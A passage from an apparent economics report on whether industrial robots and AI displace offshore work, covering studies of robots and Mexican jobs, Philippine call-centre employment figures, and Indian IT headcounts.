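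| Taxi driver | Little | None | Most | Driverless taxis work in some cities, with occasional advice from abroad |
| Office cleaner | None | None | Some | Robots can clean open floors but not desks, toilets or stairs |
| Shop shelf stacker | Little | None | Some | Robots can handle uniform items, and operators abroad can correct mistakes |
| Factory assembler | Most | None | Most | The whole factory can move, and robots do repetitive work well |

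Programming, call-centre work and bookkeeping are the jobs most clearly open to both offshoring and automation. Contract lawyers and radiologists are less exposed than their ability to work remotely suggests, because the law restricts who can do parts of their jobs.

A single score for "automation" would group bookkeepers with taxi drivers, although only bookkeeping can be offshored without a robot. A bank that stopped using software for its accounts could hire a bookkeeper in Manila, while a taxi company that gave up its driverless cars would have to hire local drivers. A person abroad could drive a taxi or stack shelves only through a robot.

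Only factory assemblers have "most" under both offshoring and robots in the table. A carmaker can build its cars where wages are low, or keep the factory at home and install robots. If robots become cheap enough, they could remove the reason for moving the factory abroad.

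## Did factory robots bring offshored work home?

Factories offer the best test of whether machines and foreign workers are substitutes, because manufacturers have used both for decades. Nobody has kept a record of the software that answers telephone calls comparable to the data on manufacturing. The International Federation of Robotics has counted robot shipments by country and industry since 1993, and customs records show which parts firms buy abroad.

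Adidas had long made its shoes in countries such as China and Vietnam when it opened "Speedfactories" in Germany and Atlanta, where robots did most of the work. They employed about 160 people, while a typical shoe factory in Asia employs more than 1,000. The Speedfactories seemed to show that robots would bring factories home, but in November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both and use their technology at suppliers in Asia. One company's experience can support either view, so economists have looked for patterns across industries and regions.

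### How economists measure exposure to robots

No register lists the robots in each town or the foreign workers they replaced, so Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, estimated how strongly American robots competed with workers in different parts of Mexico.

Suppose American carmakers install 10,000 robots, and imports from Mexico equal 5 per cent of American car output. Faber's method treats 5 per cent of the robots, or 500, as competing with Mexican workers. It assigns 50 of those robots to a Mexican town with a tenth of the country's car-industry export jobs. If 25,000 people work in the town, its exposure from the car industry is two robots per 1,000 workers. The town's total exposure is the sum of these figures across all industries.

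The industry data come from the early 1990s, before robots were common, so a town's later troubles can't affect them. But conditions in Mexico could still affect American robot purchases, for example if carmakers bought robots because Mexican workers were becoming scarce. Faber therefore used the growth in robot use in nine European countries to predict growth in the United States. Those countries buy little from Mexico, so they probably bought robots because robots were getting better and cheaper.

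### Evidence that robots replaced foreign workers

Mexico has many maquiladoras, factories that import parts duty-free, assemble them and export the product, mostly to the United States. Their share of Mexican manufacturing jobs rose from 4 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 2002. Faber compared 1,805 local areas between 1990 and 2015. Only 251 of them had any exposure to American robots.

In an area with average exposure, the share of working-age people with jobs was 0.43 percentage points lower than it would have been without the robots. Across Mexico, that is about 270,000 jobs, or slightly more than one for every robot installed in the United States. Machine operators with little schooling lost the most. Exports and the number of export factories also fell, which supports the explanation that the work went to robots.

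Most American robots did not replace Mexican workers. Earlier research found that a robot replaces about six American workers, and an American factory worker produces about four times as much as a Mexican one, so a robot could replace about 24 Mexican workers. If all 234,000 robots installed between 1993 and 2015 had done so, Mexico would have lost 5.6 million jobs. The estimated loss is about 5 per cent of that.

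The estimate holds up in several checks. The exposed areas had not been doing worse than others before 1990, and leaving out any one industry barely changes the result. But comparing areas misses anything that affected all of Mexico equally, such as cheaper American goods, so the national total is less certain than the differences between areas. Chinese competition also hit some of the same industries, and Faber's adjustment for it may be incomplete.

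*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) also examined Mexico, using export records for each municipality from 2004 to 2014. It found that one more robot per 1,000 American workers reduced growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. The actual increase in robots was about half that, so the effect over the decade was probably 3 to 4 per cent. The study found no effect on overall wage employment, so the evidence for a fall in exports is stronger than the evidence for a fall in jobs.

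Dijkstra and Wacker (2025), in *Robots, shoring patterns, and employment*, report that Kugler and co-authors (2020) found that Colombian workers also compete with robots in richer countries. Stemmler (2019) found that foreign robots reduced manufacturing jobs in Brazil by cutting its exports of finished goods.

If robots in American factories replaced work done abroad, American firms should also have bought fewer foreign parts. Bonfiglioli, Crinò, Gancia and Papadakis tested this in a chapter of Ing and Grossman's *Robots and AI* (2023). They measured robot adoption by American robot imports, since the United States makes few robots itself. They measured offshoring by the share of inputs that firms buy abroad, and estimated both for 66 industries and 722 local areas.

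Offshoring fell, or grew more slowly, where robot imports grew faster. In an area with average growth in robot imports, the foreign share of inputs ended each decade about 0.6 to 1 percentage points lower than it otherwise would have. That is substantial, because the foreign share averaged only 4.8 per cent on the broader of two measures.

Even so, robots reduced manufacturing employment in the same average area by about 2 per cent of the population per decade, while employment in other industries rose by about as much. The losses were mainly in jobs that robots could do but firms could not easily send abroad.

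Areas that had offshored more lost fewer factory jobs to robots, presumably because some of the robots replaced workers abroad. In a simpler version of the estimate, average growth in robot imports reduced manufacturing employment by 1.5 percentage points per decade in an area with no offshoring and by 0.9 points in an area with average offshoring. The loss would disappear where firms bought about 11 per cent of their inputs abroad, a level few areas reached.

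Bonfiglioli and colleagues had no direct count of the robots in each industry, so they divided national robot imports among industries according to how much machinery of any kind each one imported. An industry that imported many printing presses would therefore appear to have bought robots. The researchers also call any slowdown in offshoring "reshoring", even if no factory came back.

Krenz, Prettner and Strulik tried to measure how much work returned. The measure identifies industries that shifted from foreign to domestic inputs, and excludes changes that only reflect growth or a different mix of products (Krenz and Strulik, 2021, *Quantifying reshoring at the macro-level*). One more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 3.5 per cent more reshoring, or 2.5 per cent in the estimate designed to isolate the effect of robots. *Low-Skilled Worker Perspectives in the Face of Robots and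 Reshoring* (Global Labor Organization, 2020) reports that reshoring was linked to higher pay and employment only for high-skilled workers.

That result fits their model, in which firms bring work home to have robots do it. Tariffs and higher wages abroad also encourage reshoring in the model, but protectionism speeds up the return of production without helping low-skilled workers, according to the World Economic Forum's *Industrial robots are bringing jobs back home, but not for low-skilled workers* (2019).

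### Evidence that robots increased trade

Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers (2020) found in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* that rich countries bought more from poor ones after installing robots. They followed trade by country and industry over about two decades. To separate the effect of robots from other causes of trade, they used a country's wages, how many of an industry's tasks robots could do, and the number of robots worldwide to predict where firms would install robots.

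When an industry in a rich country used 10 per cent more robots, its imports from less developed countries rose by 6.1 per cent and its exports to them by 11.8 per cent. Most of the extra imports were parts and components. If trade had been balanced at first, the less developed countries would sell more but have a trade deficit in that industry.

These figures are averages across rich countries. Faber points out that the rise in imports disappears when the analysis covers only the United States, so the figures conflict less with the evidence from Mexico than they seem to. They also measure the value of trade, which can rise while employment falls.

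Firm-level data show more directly what happens after a company buys robots. Stapleton and Webb (2020), in *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that robots increased firms' imports from lower-income countries and the number of affiliates they had there. They used patent texts to identify when robots became able to do particular tasks, which let them separate firms' opportunities to automate from their other reasons for investing.

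A later study of Spanish firms by Cilekoglu and co-authors (2024), which Dijkstra and Wacker summarise, also found that robots increased purchases from abroad and did not affect purchases at home. But studies of single firms can miss effects on the industry as a whole. A firm that buys robots may grow by taking customers from its rivals, and if the rivals then import less, the industry may not import more overall.

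Dijkstra and Wacker avoided that problem by studying whole industries. They compared averages for 2004–2008 and 2014–2018 across 15 industries in 35 countries. The table shows how much more each quantity grew in the industries that adopted robots fastest than in those that adopted them slowest.

| | Extra growth over the decade |
|---|---|
| Output | 18.4% |
| Value added by the industry itself | 20.1% |
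| Employment | 14.3% |
| Inputs from other firms in the same country | 12.9% |
| Inputs from abroad | 15.7% |

Only the figures for output and value added are clearly different from zero. All the measures grew by roughly similar amounts, so robots had almost no relation to the share of production done at home.

Dijkstra and Wacker argue that Krenz and her co-authors found a link between robots and reshoring because they looked only at industries that were already reshoring. In Dijkstra and Wacker's data, the domestic share rose in 135 of 509 cases, and in those cases robots were associated with a larger shift towards home. In the rest, robots were associated with a shift abroad. Part of this contrast is automatic, because Dijkstra and Wacker sorted the cases by the outcome they were trying to explain. Still, the contrast shows that we can learn little about other industries from a study of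 reshoring ones.

Their evidence is only a correlation. An industry with rising sales can afford more robots and needs more parts, even if the robots cause none of its growth. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than Faber's, although it covers many more countries.

### How robots can both replace and create work abroad

Suppose an American company makes 100,000 washing machines a year at a cost of $200 each. For each machine, it buys a welded frame for $30 and a set of wires for $20 from Mexico. Robots can weld, but they are bad at handling loose wires.

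The company now buys a robot that cuts the cost of each machine by $20. It lowers its price, and sales rise to 120,000. The effect on Mexico depends on whose work the robot does.

| | Before | Robot replaces welders in the US | Robot replaces welders in Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a machine | $200 | $180 | $180 |
| Machines sold | 100,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Mexican parts in each machine | $50 | $50 | $20 |
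| Total spent on Mexican parts | $5.0 million | $6.0 million | $2.4 million |

Economists call the fall in Mexican parts per machine the replacement effect and the rise caused by higher sales the scale effect. If the robot does welding that Americans used to do, only the scale effect applies to Mexico, so Mexico gains. If the robot replaces the Mexican frame, sales would have to reach 250,000 for Mexico to earn as much as it did at first.

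Suppose there are ten such companies, and nine replace American welders while one replaces Mexican welders. Their total spending on Mexican parts rises from $50 million to $56.4 million, but the Mexican town that welded frames for the tenth company loses its customer. A researcher who looks at total trade finds that robots increased imports, even though one who compares towns can find that robots eliminated jobs.

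The scale effect also depends on where a company can sell, since a company that already supplies everyone who wants its product has less room to grow. According to a chapter by Aghion and co-authors in Ing and Grossman, firms in France that automated expanded their exports, partly at the expense of foreign competitors, and employment in automating industries rose. Arias, César and colleagues (2024) argue in *Industrial automation as a driver of job creation* that automation creates jobs where firms have more opportunities to trade, and that it increases demand for raw materials and standard parts from abroad.

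### Why timing matters

Faber found no clear effect of robots on Mexican employment in the 1990s. The entire effect came after 2000, as robots became more numerous and capable. In the United States, robot imports stayed low until the mid-2000s and rose quickly after 2010, when offshoring began to fall.

In the model by Bonfiglioli and colleagues, offshoring can cause this change because it raises foreign wages as it spreads. Once a robot costs less than a foreign worker, robots start to replace workers abroad as well as at home.

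The average price of an industrial robot also fell, from $68,659 in 2005 to $27,074 in 2017, according to Ing and Grossman. Installation adds 40 to 150 per cent to the purchase price, so a robot bought in 2017 cost about $38,000 to $68,000 in total.

Whether robots increase or reduce offshoring also depends on what a company has already offshored. A company that still welds at home can replace its own welders with robots, and it may offshore more by spending the savings on finding suppliers in poorer countries. A company that has already moved all its welding to Mexico has no welders left to replace at home, so welding robots can only reduce the work it does in Mexico.

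The data in these studies end by 2018, before the pandemic and the latest tariffs gave firms new reasons to avoid foreign suppliers. Dijkstra and Wacker suspect that some firms now buy robots because they can no longer rely on imports, rather than because robots have become cheaper than foreign workers. They cite US research by Firooz, Leduc and Liu suggesting that uncertainty about trade leads firms to use fewer foreign inputs. In a 2025 policy brief for SUERF, a European research network, they add that most countries must import their robots from a few producers, so a firm that automates to avoid foreign suppliers may come to depend on other foreign suppliers.

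Production that does return may need more people than planned. Woom, which makes children's bicycles, wanted to move production from Bangladesh to an almost fully automated factory in Poland, but full automation proved impractical, and people still work on the factory floor. A company therefore can't decide whether to move production based on the price of robots alone.

### What carries over to services

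Software can also have a replacement effect and a scale effect. A bank that uses software to do its own staff's work may grow and buy more services from Manila. But if the software answers calls that workers in Manila used to answer, Manila loses that work unless the number of calls rises a great deal. Companies had already sent much of their routine telephone work abroad before capable software arrived, so offshore call centres are in much the same position as the town that welded the frames.

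Shipping costs give a manufacturer a reason to put robots near its customers. A robot that makes frames in Ohio, for example, saves the cost of bringing them from Mexico. A phone call has no freight cost, and software can answer it from a computer almost anywhere, so automating calls can end jobs in Manila without bringing a workplace back to Ohio.

Software also spreads faster than robots, because a firm doesn't have to install a new machine at every site. The effect of robots on Mexico built up over 15 years, and a similar change in services could take much less time.

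Finally, a company that owns a factory in Mexico has already paid for the building and machines, so it may keep using them even if a new robot at home would be slightly cheaper. A bank that hires a call-centre contractor owns none of the offices or equipment, so it can order fewer hours when the contract comes up for renewal, or sooner if the contract allows. A bank with its own centre in Hyderabad would lose more by closing it, but it can stop replacing people who leave.

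## Has AI reduced call-centre work abroad?

Call-centre employment in the Philippines is still growing four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though more slowly than before. The Philippines is a good place to look for an effect of AI because it handles more calls for foreign companies than any other country and its trade associations publish headcounts every year. However, those headcounts include many people who never speak to customers, which press reports often overlook.

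### The Philippine figures

The widest count, from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), covers the whole outsourcing industry, including programmers, medical billing staff and animators. The figures below are from IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), except the 2027 forecast, which is from 菲律宾商报's *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026), a report in Manila's Chinese-language press.

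| | Workers (millions) | Growth | Revenue (US$ billions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.15 | | 22.9 | |
| 2017 | 1.17 | 1.7% | 23.4 | 2.2% |
| 2018 | 1.23 | 5.1% | 24.8 | 6.0% |
| 2019 | 1.30 | 5.7% | 26.3 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 1.32 | 1.5% | 26.5 | 0.8% |
| 2021 | 1.45 | 9.8% | 29.5 | 11.3% |
| 2022 | 1.57 | 8.3% | 32.5 | 10.2% |
| 2023 | 1.70 | 8.3% | 35.5 | 9.2% |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 7.1% | 38.0 | 7.0% |
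| 2025 | 1.89 | 3.8% | 40.3 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 | 2.6% | 42.3 | 5.0% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 1.99 | 2.6% | 45.0 | 6.4% |

A second trade body, the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines (CXAP), counts only contact centres and related business services. *AI remains helpful to contact centers—group* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that this part of the industry had 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, and that CXAP expects 1.73 million in 2026. The sector's revenue rose from $31.7 billion in 2024 to $33.9 billion in 2025 and is forecast to reach $35.7 billion in 2026. The 1.68 million workers still include accountants, human resources staff and content moderators, so the number of Filipinos who answer customers is lower.

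Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. This figure appears to come from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), whose series covers the whole IT and business-process industry and shows growth of 64 per cent, to 1.89 million.

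IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, says revenue is growing faster than employment because AI is making the work more valuable. But revenue also grew faster than employment in most years before ChatGPT. Revenue per worker rose by only about 7 per cent between 2016 and 2025, while American prices rose by about a third, so foreign clients were paying less per worker after inflation.

The slowdown in hiring is better evidence of an effect. CXAP's president, Haidee Enriquez, has said that new technology is slowing headcount growth, according to The Freeman, a Philippine newspaper. But employment had grown unusually fast from 2021 to 2024, when companies everywhere were buying more online and remote services. Growth in 2025 was close to the 2016 to 2020 average of 3.5 per cent a year, and only the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are below it.

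IBPAP has also lowered its employment forecast. In September 2025 it expected 1.97 million workers and $42 billion in revenue in 2026, according to Manila Bulletin's *IT-BPM sector raises 2026 revenue target to $42 billion* (2025). A year later it expected 30,000 fewer workers but slightly more revenue.

The change to the 2028 targets is much larger. In 2022 the industry aimed to have 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. In July 2026 IBPAP (2026) replaced those targets with ranges of 1.85 million to 2.14 million workers and $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in revenue. At the bottom of the range, the industry would employ about 40,000 fewer people than in 2025.

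Madrid blamed AI, changes in what clients buy and competition from other countries, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). But the old target may have been too high. The economist JC Punongbayan calculates in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that reaching it from 2025 would have taken growth of about 9.6 per cent a year, compared with about 4 per cent for the top of the new range.

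### India and other countries

India does not seem to have a comparable recent count of call-centre workers. The bank ING found in September 2026 that growth in India's outsourcing was moving away from customer support, data entry and document checking towards analytics and software (Business Standard, *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING*, 2026). Exports of business services, such as accounting, research and engineering, have more than doubled their share of India's economy since before the pandemic, to 3.3 per cent. Total exports can therefore grow while call-centre work stagnates.

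The analyst firm Cavell expects the number of human contact-centre agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029. It also estimates that automation will prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being created. If Cavell is right, automation will cancel more than half of the growth that would otherwise occur, without the total falling in any year.

Call-centre employment in the United States may already be falling. In *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, Lewis cites a benchmarking report that found 218,000 fewer frontline customer-contact workers in 2025 than in 2024, a fall of nearly 8 per cent. A decline is plausible, but its size is doubtful. Lewis writes for a company that sells voice AI, and the figure seems to come from subtracting a 2025 headcount from the starting point of a government projection, which may not cover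 the same people.

### Does cheaper service create more work?

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is helping offshore call centres grow. In a post that Rogelberg quotes, Slok compares the call centres to coal. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use, because they made coal worth burning in more places. Slok thinks companies will likewise serve more customers, in more ways, as each contact gets cheaper.

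In *Where Is the AI Jobs Shock*, Slok (August 2026) also argues that if AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, the effect should appear first in the Philippines and India, where he says outsourcing accounts for a large share of employment. Instead, unemployment in both countries has fallen since 2021, to about 5 per cent in the Philippines and 6 per cent in India.

National unemployment is too coarse a measure to show whether AI has reduced call-centre work. The Philippines has roughly 50 million workers, and the whole outsourcing industry employs less than 4 per cent of them. If a tenth of the 1.68 million people in contact centres and related services lost their jobs and none found other work, unemployment would rise by about a third of a percentage point. In Slok's figures, Philippine unemployment rose by more than that within a few months, from about 4 per cent in March 2026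 to about 5 per cent in July. The comparison with 2021 also starts during the pandemic, when Philippine unemployment was about 9 per cent.

The argument from coal is harder to dismiss. Cheaper customer service can increase demand for it, as in the earlier example of the firm that went from answering 10,000 calls a week to 25,000. A CXAP survey offers some evidence for this. Call-centre executives named more work from existing clients as the main source of growth in 2025, followed by new clients and then AI and other new technology. Several companies are also expanding. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that Concentrix, a large contractor, plans a site near Manila with 4,000 jobs.

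But Philippine employment can grow even if companies worldwide don't buy more customer service, because work can move there from other countries. IBPAP estimates that the Philippines had 17 per cent of the world's outsourcing workers in 2025, up from 15 per cent in 2022. If its share had stayed at 15 per cent, it would have had about 1.67 million outsourcing workers instead of 1.89 million, which suggests that about 220,000 of the 320,000 jobs it added came from its larger share. The shares are rounded, so the number could be anywhere from about 115,000 to all 320,000.

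Companies still have a reason to move calls abroad because wages are lower there. Rogelberg puts pay in Philippine call centres at about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States. To cut costs, an American company could automate its simplest calls and send more of the others to the Philippines. Employment there would rise while the total number of agents fell.

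Testing Slok's argument properly would require data on how many calls and messages companies handle and what they pay for each, but the trade associations publish neither figure. Revenue per worker doesn't help much, because it can rise when agents handle more calls, when clients pay more per call, or when contractors take on more specialised work.

### What a rising total can hide

Hiring of beginners can fall while total employment rises. CXAP's figures imply that the number of workers grew by about 60,000 in 2025, but call centres hire many more people than that because they must also replace those who leave. If 30 per cent of the 1.62 million workers from 2024 left during the year, employers would have had to hire 546,000 people to reach the 2025 total. If only 25 per cent left, employers would have needed to hire 465,000 people to reach the same total, which is 81,000 fewer openings.

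This matters in the Philippines, which produces about 850,000 graduates a year, according to Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*. Punongbayan cites an August 2026 Stanford study that traced weak employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI mainly to reduced hiring. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of Philippine call centres.

Contracts also delay the effect of AI. Suppose a contractor's agreements last four years, a quarter of them expire each year, and every client renews for 20 per cent fewer hours because of AI. The contractor loses 5 per cent of its work in the first year. If it wins new work equal to 8 per cent of the original total, its headcount still grows by 3 per cent, roughly the growth the Philippine industry expects. By the end of the fourth year, the contractor has lost a fifth of its original work.

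The way clients pay contractors can speed up automation. A contractor paid by the hour loses revenue when software makes its agents faster, so it has little reason to automate. Ammachchi reports that more clients now pay for results, such as each problem solved. The contractor then keeps the savings from solving the same problems with fewer people, at least until the client negotiates a lower price. In a Gartner survey, 91 per cent of 321 customer-service leaders also said that their executives were pushing them to adopt AI in 2026.

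### Signs of displacement

The best-known claim that AI is already replacing offshore workers comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. They found that companies saved money by "replacing BPOs and external agencies, not cutting internal staff" (quoted in Axios, *AI is already displacing these jobs*, 2025). Some companies saved $2 million to $10 million a year on outsourced customer service and document processing, according to *Beyond the Hype*, a summary by the software company Serokell.

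If a company would rather cancel a contract than dismiss its own staff, AI will affect offshore jobs first. But the savings are small next to the size of the industry. A Philippine contact centre earns about $20,000 a year per worker, so a saving of $10 million corresponds to about 500 jobs there. About 120 companies would have to save that much to offset the 60,000 jobs the sector added in 2025.

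The report also can't establish how common such savings are, because its participants were not a random sample and executives who have spent heavily on AI have reason to report success. Some of the cancelled contracts may have been with agencies in the same country as the client company.

Outsource Accelerator's *AI hits outsourced jobs first, spares U.S. workforce* describes an organisation that saved $8 million a year with a tool that cost $8,000. This example is hard to believe, because even if the licence cost that little, the organisation would also have had to pay people to connect the tool to its records and check the results.

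Filipino workers' groups say that the official figures hide job losses. Philippine law lets an employer put workers on "floating status", which means suspending them without pay, for up to six months. Ammachchi reports that the American contractor TTEC allegedly put at least 1,500 call-centre workers on this status. Former employees said they had lost their jobs because the telephone company Verizon ended its contract with TTEC. If headcounts include suspended workers, the totals may not show job cuts for several months.

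The TTEC case doesn't show whether Verizon automated the work, gave it to another contractor or took it back. The BPO Industry Employees Network, a workers' group, blames AI more directly. In *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026), one of its officers said the group had documented plans to introduce AI that led to temporary layoffs. The group has not published a count comparable with the industry's.

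### When AI helps the agent

Most of the customer-service agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond worked in the Philippines, which makes the study especially relevant to offshoring. The agents answered technical questions by text chat for a company that sold software to small American businesses. An AI assistant suggested replies and relevant documents, which the agents could use, change or ignore. The study found that agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average.

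The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. Their data covered about 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, about 1,600 of whom received the assistant. The company did not choose these agents at random, except in a small pilot, but their performance improved soon after they got the assistant, which makes other explanations for the improvement less likely.

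The least experienced and least skilled agents solved about 30 per cent more problems per hour with the AI assistant. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The researchers think the AI had learned from the best agents' chats and passed on their methods.

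The study measured agents' productivity but not the company's total hiring, so it can't show whether the company ended up needing fewer people. It does show that AI can make new agents useful sooner, which matters most where many agents are new.

Suppose the assistant makes new agents 30 per cent faster and experienced ones 5 per cent faster. If half of a company's agents abroad are new, compared with a quarter of those at home, and all start out equally fast, the average gain is 17.5 per cent abroad and 11.25 per cent at home. If wages stay the same, the cost per call abroad falls by about 5 per cent relative to the cost at home. If the proportions were reversed, the same software would make calls handled at home relatively cheaper.

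A later experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gave AI help to randomly chosen agents. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that these agents identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received better ratings. But customers came back with the same problem about as often as before. Companies that judge AI only by chat length may therefore overestimate how much work it saves. The results also make it unlikely that faster service depends on helping foreign agents write better English.

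### Software that changes accents

Accent software changes an agent's accent during a call. Programs such as the one from Sanas, which Teleperformance introduced for its Indian agents, produce the altered speech a fraction of a second after the agent speaks and are designed to keep the agent's tone. The software still needs an agent to decide what to say, unlike voice AI that answers calls by itself, although both may use similar speech technology.

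Suppose a seat in India costs $10 an hour. If the software makes calls 5 per cent shorter because callers ask agents to repeat themselves less often, it is worth up to 50 cents an hour. It is worth more if it wins a client who would otherwise insist on American agents.

Accent software is probably a complement to offshoring, because its value comes from making cheap foreign labour easier to sell. A company that answers every call with AI has no use for it, and one with only American agents has little. But independent evidence that the software brings in contracts is scarce, and its value would fall if American regulators required agents to tell callers where they are.

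### Three companies that replaced agents

In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said the company had cut its customer-support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents were handling much of the work. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so it had a commercial interest in making this claim. The company said it had moved hundreds of the affected employees into other jobs, such as sales.

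Rogelberg still cited the cut in August 2026, and Salesforce does not appear to have reversed it. But the company became more cautious about the technology in late 2025. It began relying more on fixed rules to make its AI agents predictable, and one of its executives said people there had trusted language models more a year earlier. Benioff said the work went to software. Salesforce has offices in many countries, so the figure does not show how many of the lost jobs were abroad.

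In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month (Ravindran et al.). Klarna said this was equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. Most of Klarna's agents worked for outside contractors, so it could reduce their hours without dismissing its own employees.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of service. The company started recruiting people to work from home, with flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a human. This recruitment began as a very small trial, though many reports treated it as a retreat from AI. In November 2025 Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than when it started. The software therefore still seems to do most of the work that contractors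 lost. Those contractors operated in several countries, so some of the lost work was probably offshore.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs. It had announced the cuts in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

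In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were still needed and let the 45 employees keep them, so the work stayed in Australia. At about the same time, the union accused the bank of cutting technology jobs in Australia while hiring for similar ones in India.

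## Has AI reduced IT work abroad?

India's five largest IT contractors employed nearly 50,000 fewer people in September 2026 than in March 2023, but they made their deepest cuts before AI could do much programming. Total employment in Indian IT has kept growing because other employers hired more people than the big contractors lost. So far AI has had a clearer effect on prices and on which workers firms want than on the total number of jobs.

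### Headcount and revenue

The five contractors are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. The table uses their annual results up to March 2025, then adds the changes reported in IANS's *Top IT firms' hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* and Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The totals include staff outside India.

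| | Staff (millions) | Change since the row above | Revenue in the year to that date (US$ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 1.51 | | 70 |
| March 2023 | 1.59 | about +85,000 | 76 |
| March 2024 | 1.52 | about −69,000 | 78 |
| March 2025 | 1.54 | +12,718 | 80 |
| March 2026 | 1.53 | −7,389 | |
| September 2026 | 1.55 | +16,055 | |

The firms hired heavily during the pandemic, when clients were moving their business online, but their workforces shrank in the year to March 2024 as orders weakened. Coding assistants then mostly suggested a few lines at a time, so little of that fall can be due to AI. Revenue per worker rose by about 6 per cent between the years to March 2023 and March 2025, roughly as much as American prices did. If AI was already making programmers much faster, clients were getting the benefit through lower prices for the firms' work.

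TCS accounts for the fall in the year to March 2026. According to People Matters, a human resources magazine, it cut its workforce by 25,816 between April and December 2025, and more than 12,000 of those who left were middle or senior managers. Tech Mahindra also lost 1,108 people over the full year, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *Top five IT firms shed nearly 7k jobs in FY26*. The other three firms grew overall, but largely by buying other companies, which adds staff without creating jobs.

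The same five firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, but they had lost about 10,500 in the six months before that. They therefore had only about 5,600 more people than in September 2025, a rise of 0.4 per cent. In *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, Dhruvaraj (2026) gives revenue growth for July to September 2026, excluding currency movements, of between 0.6 per cent at Wipro and 7.2 per cent at Tech Mahindra. The average, weighted by firm size, is about 2.5 per cent, so revenue grew faster than headcount.

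Two staffing firms reported 3 per cent declines in October 2026, but they measured different things. Xpheno reported a fall in staff in the IT and engineering departments of leading technology companies, where more people left than joined, according to Mathrubhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper. TeamLease Digital reported a fall in hiring, according to the Business Standard article. Neither figure contradicts the net change of 16,055 in the total headcount of five firms over six months. A 3 per cent fall in headcount at those five firms would have been a loss of about 46,000 people.

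### AI or weak client spending?

The slowdown in Indian IT began about four years ago, around the time of ChatGPT's release and well before coding agents. The credit-rating firm Crisil blames both AI and weak spending by American and European clients, according to IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026). AI leads clients to renegotiate contracts and delay projects while they reconsider what to buy. The two causes are hard to separate because a client short of money also has more reason to demand a discount for AI.

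Sudden changes in hiring probably reflect clients' budgets more than AI. Demand for technology workers in India was 22 per cent lower in June 2026 than in March, according to Xpheno figures in The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026). Xpheno's co-founder, Kamal Karanth, attributes the sector's instability to repeated shocks in its main export markets. AI improved quickly in 2026, but large companies rarely reorganise their software work within three months.

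HCLTech's results show the effect of AI more clearly. The company earned $219 million from what it calls advanced AI services in July to September 2026, about $96 million more than a year earlier. Its total revenue, about $3.6 billion a quarter, grew by 2.6 per cent, or about $95 million, so revenue from its other services did not grow. Managers told investors that they could offset "AI-related deflation", a fall in what clients pay for older services. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) raises the possibility that some AI revenue across the sector replaces work that the firms used to sell under another name.

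Revenue in rupees hides some of this weakness. HCLTech's rose by 13.9 per cent in the year to April–June 2026, according to *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026), but when the rupee falls, each dollar a client pays converts into more rupees.

### Work that moves to captive centres

When an American bank moves software testing from Infosys to its own office in Hyderabad, Infosys needs fewer people but the work stays in India. Headcounts at the big contractors can therefore fall while offshoring grows.

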